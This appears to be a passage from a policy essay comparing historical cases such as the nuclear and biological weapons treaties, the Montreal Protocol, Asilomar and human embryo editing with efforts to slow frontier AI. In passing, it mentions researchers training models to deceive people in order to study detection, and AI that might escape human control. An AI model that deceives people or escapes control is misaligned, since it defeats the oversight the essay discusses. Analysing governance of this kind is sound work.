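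The treaty did much less to slow the countries in front. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in 1986, almost all of them American or Soviet. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for keeping new competitors out of a race, but a poor one for persuading the leaders to slow down. A similar AI treaty might keep other countries from building frontier models while the United States and China carried on. That could still be worthwhile, since fewer teams usually make for a safer race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though the two remaining countries would be just as hostile to each other as before.

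### Whether AI could have a similar bargain

A treaty could offer countries cheap and reliable access to the best AI models if they agreed not to train their own. This kind of exchange was possible with nuclear power because a country can get most of the economic benefit by buying reactor fuel, without learning to enrich uranium, which is the most dangerous part.

That separation is weaker in AI. The model that is most useful to a drug company may also be the most dangerous one, and a country that only rents it depends on a supplier that can end its access. Sharing also carries risks. In its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country with access to a powerful model could likewise train its own model on that model's answers.

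The IAEA's bookkeeping has no direct equivalent for AI models. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could instead keep accounts of computing power, comparing how much computing a company's chips could have done with how much it reports. As with large nuclear plants, a small percentage error could hide a lot. For a company with a million chips, an error of 1% would hide the work of 10,000, which could train a model on the scale of the original GPT-4 in roughly two months. Such accounts would therefore be better at revealing projects that need much of a company's computing power than projects that need little of it.

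Controlling the supply of chips is more promising. A few countries control most of the technology for enriching uranium, and the supply of the most advanced chips is also concentrated. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them. The few suppliers could refuse to sell to countries outside an agreement. This would work best against latecomers, since the leading companies already have their chips.

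### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it bans the weapons for every member, including the great powers. They found this easier to accept because they had less to lose by giving up weapons that take days to work, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. He and other leaders also had an interest in stopping poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

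The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has more than 180 members. Members may keep dangerous germs and toxins for medicine, defence and other peaceful work, but not for weapons. The treaty provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto any action. Baruch had wanted to remove this veto for nuclear violations.

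The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

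An accident and a defector exposed the Soviet weapons program, which no inspector had the right to look for. Without inspections, members that complied with the treaty could not prove it either. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly running a similar program. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Alibek had a motive to excuse his own work, and Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway. Still, earlier visits would have removed one of their scientists' reasons for continuing.

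### The verification talks that failed in 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an addition to the treaty that would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept routine visits and allow investigations at short notice. In July 2001 the United States announced that it would not support the text, even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

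The American government argued that the visits would do harm without catching anyone. A fermenter that makes vaccine one month can grow anthrax the next, and a cheat could clean it before the inspectors arrived. The visitors might also learn the trade secrets of American drug companies, or find out which diseases the army could not yet defend against. Supporters of the text replied that visits could be useful without catching every cheat. A programme like Biopreparat would have had to hide from inspectors as well as satellites, and any of its thousands of employees might have accidentally revealed it.

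In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had also been running secret biodefence projects at the edge of what the treaty allows. In one, they built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said it needed to understand the threat. The treaty's main rule depends on purpose, but other countries had no way to confirm that the purpose was defensive.

AI safety research raises the same difficulty. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so they can learn to detect deception, and a company with worse intentions might do very similar work. A treaty that banned dangerous AI except for safety research would need inspectors who could tell the two apart, and companies would resist showing them the details of their work for the same reasons as the drug companies.

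Frontier AI is currently easier to monitor than biology during training, which takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, whereas a germ weapon can be made in a single room. This advantage disappears once training is over, because a finished model fits on a few hard drives and, like a vial of bacteria, can be reproduced wherever someone has the right equipment. Inspectors would therefore have the best chance of catching a violation before or during training.

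The Convention also makes it harder to be optimistic about a ban on superintelligence. The Soviet Union broke a ban on weapons that most armies hardly wanted and that brought no profit. Superintelligence promises far more military power, as well as enormous profits. On the other hand, a country that cheated on the Convention mainly endangered other people, whereas Rendall and colleagues fear that not even the country that built a superintelligence could control it. A government that believed this would have its own reasons to comply. But Stalin's government built atomic bombs even though it knew what they did to cities.

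Amodei expects a narrower agreement, against AI that helps people make biological weapons, to be the easiest to reach. The Convention suggests that signing such an agreement would be easier than checking compliance. Checking should still be easier than it is under the Convention, at least for models sold to the public. An inspector can ask a model for help with a weapon thousands of times in an afternoon, without entering a laboratory or learning how the company trained it.

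## What the control of civil technologies suggests

Governments controlled the weapons in those treaties, but private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. Profits and the wish to be first help make it hard to limit, and they have also hindered rules for civil technologies. Even so, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended almost all production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 and then resumed them under safety rules. A scientific consensus against making gene-edited babies held until a Chinese researcher broke it in 2018.

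### How DuPont came to support a ban on its own product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that were once used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, a country that gave them up alone would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every other country.

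*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, resisted regulation. DuPont asked for two or three years to settle the science, and a spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 anyway, while European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Because the United States acted alone, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

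DuPont had identified several possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but in the early 1980s it stopped paying for the research. The substitutes cost more, and no customer would buy them while CFCs were legal. A safer way of building AI could go unused for the same reason.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it, but the hole alarmed the public more than a slow decline had. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company still denied any immediate hazard, but said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if somebody provided the incentive.

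Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was following its economic interests. CFCs no longer made much money, whereas DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also hard to make, which would keep out smaller competitors. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes without giving European producers an advantage.

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science, and the timing partly supports them. In early March 1988 the company's chairman said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, but three weeks later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, it changed its mind after scientists reported that ozone had already fallen over populated parts of America and Europe. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had been moving towards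 substitutes since 1986, so the new findings only sped up the move. Both accounts can be right. DuPont acted that month because of the findings, and could afford to because it was already moving towards substitutes.

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture with its plan for AI. The same charge would have fitted DuPont quite well, because it lobbied for a rule that favoured it, but the rule was still a good one. Congress took back part of the gain by taxing the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. DuPont also gained less than it had hoped, because electronics firms didn't wait for its substitute and learned to clean circuit boards with water or to do without cleaning them.

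### Why countries joined

The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Falkner (2005) considers this only a partial solution and argues that later changes made the treaty effective. Members met every year or so to review the evidence, and by 1992 they had agreed that industrial countries would almost completely stop producing and consuming these CFCs by the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010.

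The Montreal Protocol made its controls unusually easy to tighten. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that a tighter deadline for a listed chemical binds every member six months after the members adopt it, and no parliament has to ratify the change. An AI treaty that limited computing power would need a similar rule so that its limits could be tightened as algorithms improve.

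Members also banned CFC imports from non-members in 1990 and CFC exports to them in 1993, and later refused to import their refrigerators and air conditioners. A hypothetical example shows how these restrictions changed the decision to join. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, and each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten give them up, each is 5 better off. But each country is 4 worse off if it gives them up than if it keeps them, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

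Now suppose members and non-members may not trade. If k of the other nine countries have joined, a country that joins loses its trade with the 9 − k outsiders, and a country that stays out loses its trade with the k members. Joining is better when

−4 − (9 − k) > −k

Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions can make joining a treaty attractive when enough others have joined, even though the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, joining is better once k is at least 7, or at least 5 if a fund pays 4 of the 5 that it costs to give up CFCs. The first few members would still lose by joining, so the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

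A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt a threat to impose one. Barrett thinks this threat was believable because members feared that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty and undo their cuts. The threat of trade restrictions also worked on members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Russia gave way.

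The money came from the Multilateral Fund, which the members agreed to set up in 1990 to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. Industrial countries had used more than 80% of all CFCs, and poorer ones saw no reason to pay for the damage. The OECD lists $160 million for the fund's first three years, another $80 million to cover India and China, and a little over $1 billion for 1994 to 1999. The World Bank's projects were to eliminate some 50,000 tonnes for about $250 million, or about $5 a kilogram. Barrett doubts that payments alone could have held the treaty together, since something also has to make the rich countries keep paying. But the payments made it fairer to threaten poor countries with a trade ban.

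The world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, or about a million tonnes, according to an earlier report in the same newspaper, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. By 2010 reported production had fallen almost to zero, apart from exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. Before the treaty, producers had expected growth of several per cent a year, and at 3% production would have doubled by 2010. The OECD wrote in 1997 that the ozone layer might recover by about 2040. A United Nations assessment 25 years later gave the same date for most of the world, but 2066 for Antarctica.

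Some producers cheated. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note a recent rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, from China. Scientists discovered the rise from air samples, which they can collect without the cheating country's permission, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities investigated. Scientists cannot use air samples to find out who is training a dangerous AI model.

### The pause in genetic engineering

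By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

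Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), cites Berg's recollection that universities and companies everywhere observed the pause. Berg had organised it, so he had reason to remember it favourably, but nobody has shown that he was wrong. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. These bacteria let biologists do nearly the same work with much less danger, as the new refrigerants later did for DuPont.

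In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. They were voluntary for private companies such as Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, which opened that year. Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have extended the rules to everyone but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Some cities made their own rules.

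This gap mattered in the late 1970s, when several teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England because it had no laboratory secure enough for human genes. Genentech needed no such laboratory because it was a private company and worked with synthetic DNA, and it won the race in 1978. Its method was also clever, so the rules may not have decided the race, but they restricted its university rivals more.

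People still disagree about whether Asilomar was an example of restraint. Vermeer says it is widely seen as a success, in which scientists paused, took advice and resumed safely. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright later argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which kept them in control. The meeting largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings.

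The pause took real restraint, because researchers gave up months of work in a field where the first to publish gets the credit. But the failure to address weapons was serious. Five Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar while their government was building up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to improve germ weapons. Self-regulation covered the accidents that worried the scientists, but it could not restrain a state that wanted more dangerous germs.

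A better-known appeal about AI had much less effect. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Vermeer writes that even many of the people who wrote and signed it promptly ignored it. Berg's letter was easier to follow because it came from people who would have done the experiments themselves, it named those experiments precisely, and nobody had a product to sell in 1974. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 resemble Berg's more closely in one respect, since the developers stopped their own work.

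### Editing human embryos

By the mid-2010s, CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it practical to edit human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the edits on to their own children. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed to the practice.

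In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the CCR5 gene in twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had simpler ways to prevent a father from infecting his children, so the girls ran the risks of editing for very little benefit. A third child with an edited gene was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

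Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, but they disagreed about whether a worldwide moratorium was necessary. According to Vermeer, the American science academies and the World Health Organization did not strictly recommend one, but proposed conditions for any future trials. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Since the 2010s the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications for such trials. An international summit in 2023 again called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

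Nobody has publicly claimed the birth of another gene-edited baby. He Jiankui's sentence probably helps to explain this, but so does the lack of demand, since most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. There may also have been births that nobody announced. He Jiankui revealed his experiment because he wanted to be famous, and a clinic interested only in its fee would have no reason to do the same. Vermeer adds that other researchers had known of the experiment and had not stopped it.

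A scientific norm can fail even when nearly everyone accepts it. If 1,000 laboratories could edit an embryo and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 63%. Society can tolerate that risk when a breach harms a few children, terrible as that is for them, but it could not accept the same odds of someone building an AI system that might escape human control.

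### Six attempts at control, and AI

The table compares these three cases with the three from the history of weapons. "Gain from defecting" means what a country, company or scientist could expect to gain by ignoring the rule while others kept it.

| | Gain from defecting | Actors | Detection | Safer substitutes | Payments to the reluctant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Very large | Two that mattered | Hard without intrusive inspection | None | Promise of atomic power | Never took effect |
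| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Large for some | Most of the world's states | Good at declared plants, poor elsewhere | An ally's protection | Help with nuclear power | Probably slowed the spread, but not the superpowers |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Modest for most armies | Most of the world's states | Very hard | Other weapons | Little | Large secret Soviet programme |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–76** | Scientific credit, and later profit | A small community of scientists | Fairly easy, since scientists publish | Weakened bacteria | None | Pause held, then work resumed under rules |
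| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Modest | A few large producers, many users | Good, from air samples | New chemicals within years | About $1.3 billion in the 1990s | Production almost ended |
| **Heritable editing, since 2015** | Fame and a small market | Many laboratories and clinics | Poor unless someone talks | Embryo testing | None | One known offender |
| **Slowing frontier AI, 2026** | Very large | A handful of developers, in at least two countries | Fair for large training runs, poor for research | Partial | None agreed | Undecided |

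AI most resembles the Baruch Plan in its first column, because whoever carries on while rivals wait could gain both customers and military power.

AI is closer in number of actors to the Montreal Protocol, which depended on fewer than half a dozen major chemical producers. The small number of actors is the most encouraging entry in AI's row, but it could change. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to do what only the leaders can do now.

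Forbidden AI work would be moderately hard to detect, because inspectors could spot a large training run more easily than research or a finished model. A trade ban would be harder to enforce than the one on CFCs. The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea because many such goods carried no trace of the chemicals. A drug or computer program designed by a forbidden AI might also carry no trace of the AI.

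"Partial" needs the most explanation. Existing models and narrow tools, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins, could supply many of AI's benefits without a superintelligence. They can substitute for one when a customer wants a particular job done, but not when a developer or a state wants to be more powerful than its rivals. DuPont's customers used CFCs to keep food cold, and another gas could do the same job. If researchers found a method that made AI much safer with little loss of capability, the company that owned it might lobby for a law requiring it, as DuPont did. No developer has such a method yet, and the history of CFCs suggests that even a good one may need a rule to create demand for it.

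The last gap is the easiest to fill, because governments could decide to pay. A fund could persuade countries that are not in the race, but it would do less to persuade the leaders, who would be giving up far more than $5 a kilogram.

Recombinant DNA and the Montreal Protocol are the two clear successes in the table. In both cases, defecting brought a modest gain, others could probably have detected the defection, and people had a safer way to get most of what they wanted. AI clearly has none of these three advantages today. Six cases cannot show which factor matters most, because the factors tend to change together. Having few actors is evidently not enough, because the Baruch Plan had the fewest and still failed.

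### Whether the cases are a fair sample

These comparisons depend on which cases one chooses. Vermeer examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. This is a reasonable way to test popular arguments, but famous cases may not be typical. He also counts something as a failure of governance only if somebody breaches existing controls and the result is bad. This definition does not count the Baruch Plan as a failure, because the plan never created any controls.

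Encryption belongs in this comparison mainly because, like a downloadable AI model, it is information that anyone can copy. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s. Vermeer concludes that the restrictions probably limited its spread, but that determined users still obtained it and American software companies lost sales. To comply with the rules, engineers had built deliberately weak encryption into common standards, and it was still causing security holes in 2015. He therefore warns against trying to control AI mainly by restricting software or the files that contain a trained model.

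Vermeer thinks the best analogy depends on the kind of AI. Something like the International Atomic Energy Agency could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the geneticists' approach, in which trusted public bodies help researchers agree on norms. That approach would rely on norms alone, and He Jiankui's experiment shows that norms can do little to stop one determined person.

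A sceptic can object that the successes were easy. Barrett reports the suspicion that countries usually keep treaties because they sign only what they would have done anyway. On this view, the Montreal Protocol worked because substitutes were available, and Asilomar worked because the danger was small and commercial investment had not yet begun. Neither would then be much of a guide to AI, where commercial investment began years ago.

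This objection is partly hindsight. A review of American companies' experience, quoted by the OECD, found that in 1987 industries "uniformly argued" that no acceptable, economical alternatives to CFCs existed. Many later replaced them faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. The treaty helped make the problem easy by giving chemical companies a reason to finish research that DuPont had abandoned. The objection is more persuasive about Asilomar, because the rules came under strain as soon as teams were racing to produce insulin.

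The opposite mistake is to overlook technologies that nobody built, as Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People remember the weapons that escaped control but mostly forget cancelled projects. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Once a state has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume that it could never have worked, so they see the decision as common sense rather than restraint.

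Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint and says that many need further study. Some may not belong on the list. He attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and risky, so a government could drop them without giving up much. A list of abandoned technologies cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the ones that people went on to build. The 160 cases would be 40% of the total if governments and companies had seriously considered 400 risky technologies, but only 1% if they had considered 16,000.

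Maas infers only that people should be less certain that a powerful technology is inevitable. He does not claim that restraint over AI would be easy. Several of the abandoned projects had a long and uncertain path to completion, with nothing to sell along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI earns money at each stage, and no single institution could cancel it.

Historians could test both suspicions by starting from old forecasts instead of known outcomes. They could list the technologies that experts in, say, 1960 considered dangerous and inevitable, then count how many were built and assess how strong the competition was in each case. The list would include nuclear weapons and many technologies that few people now remember.
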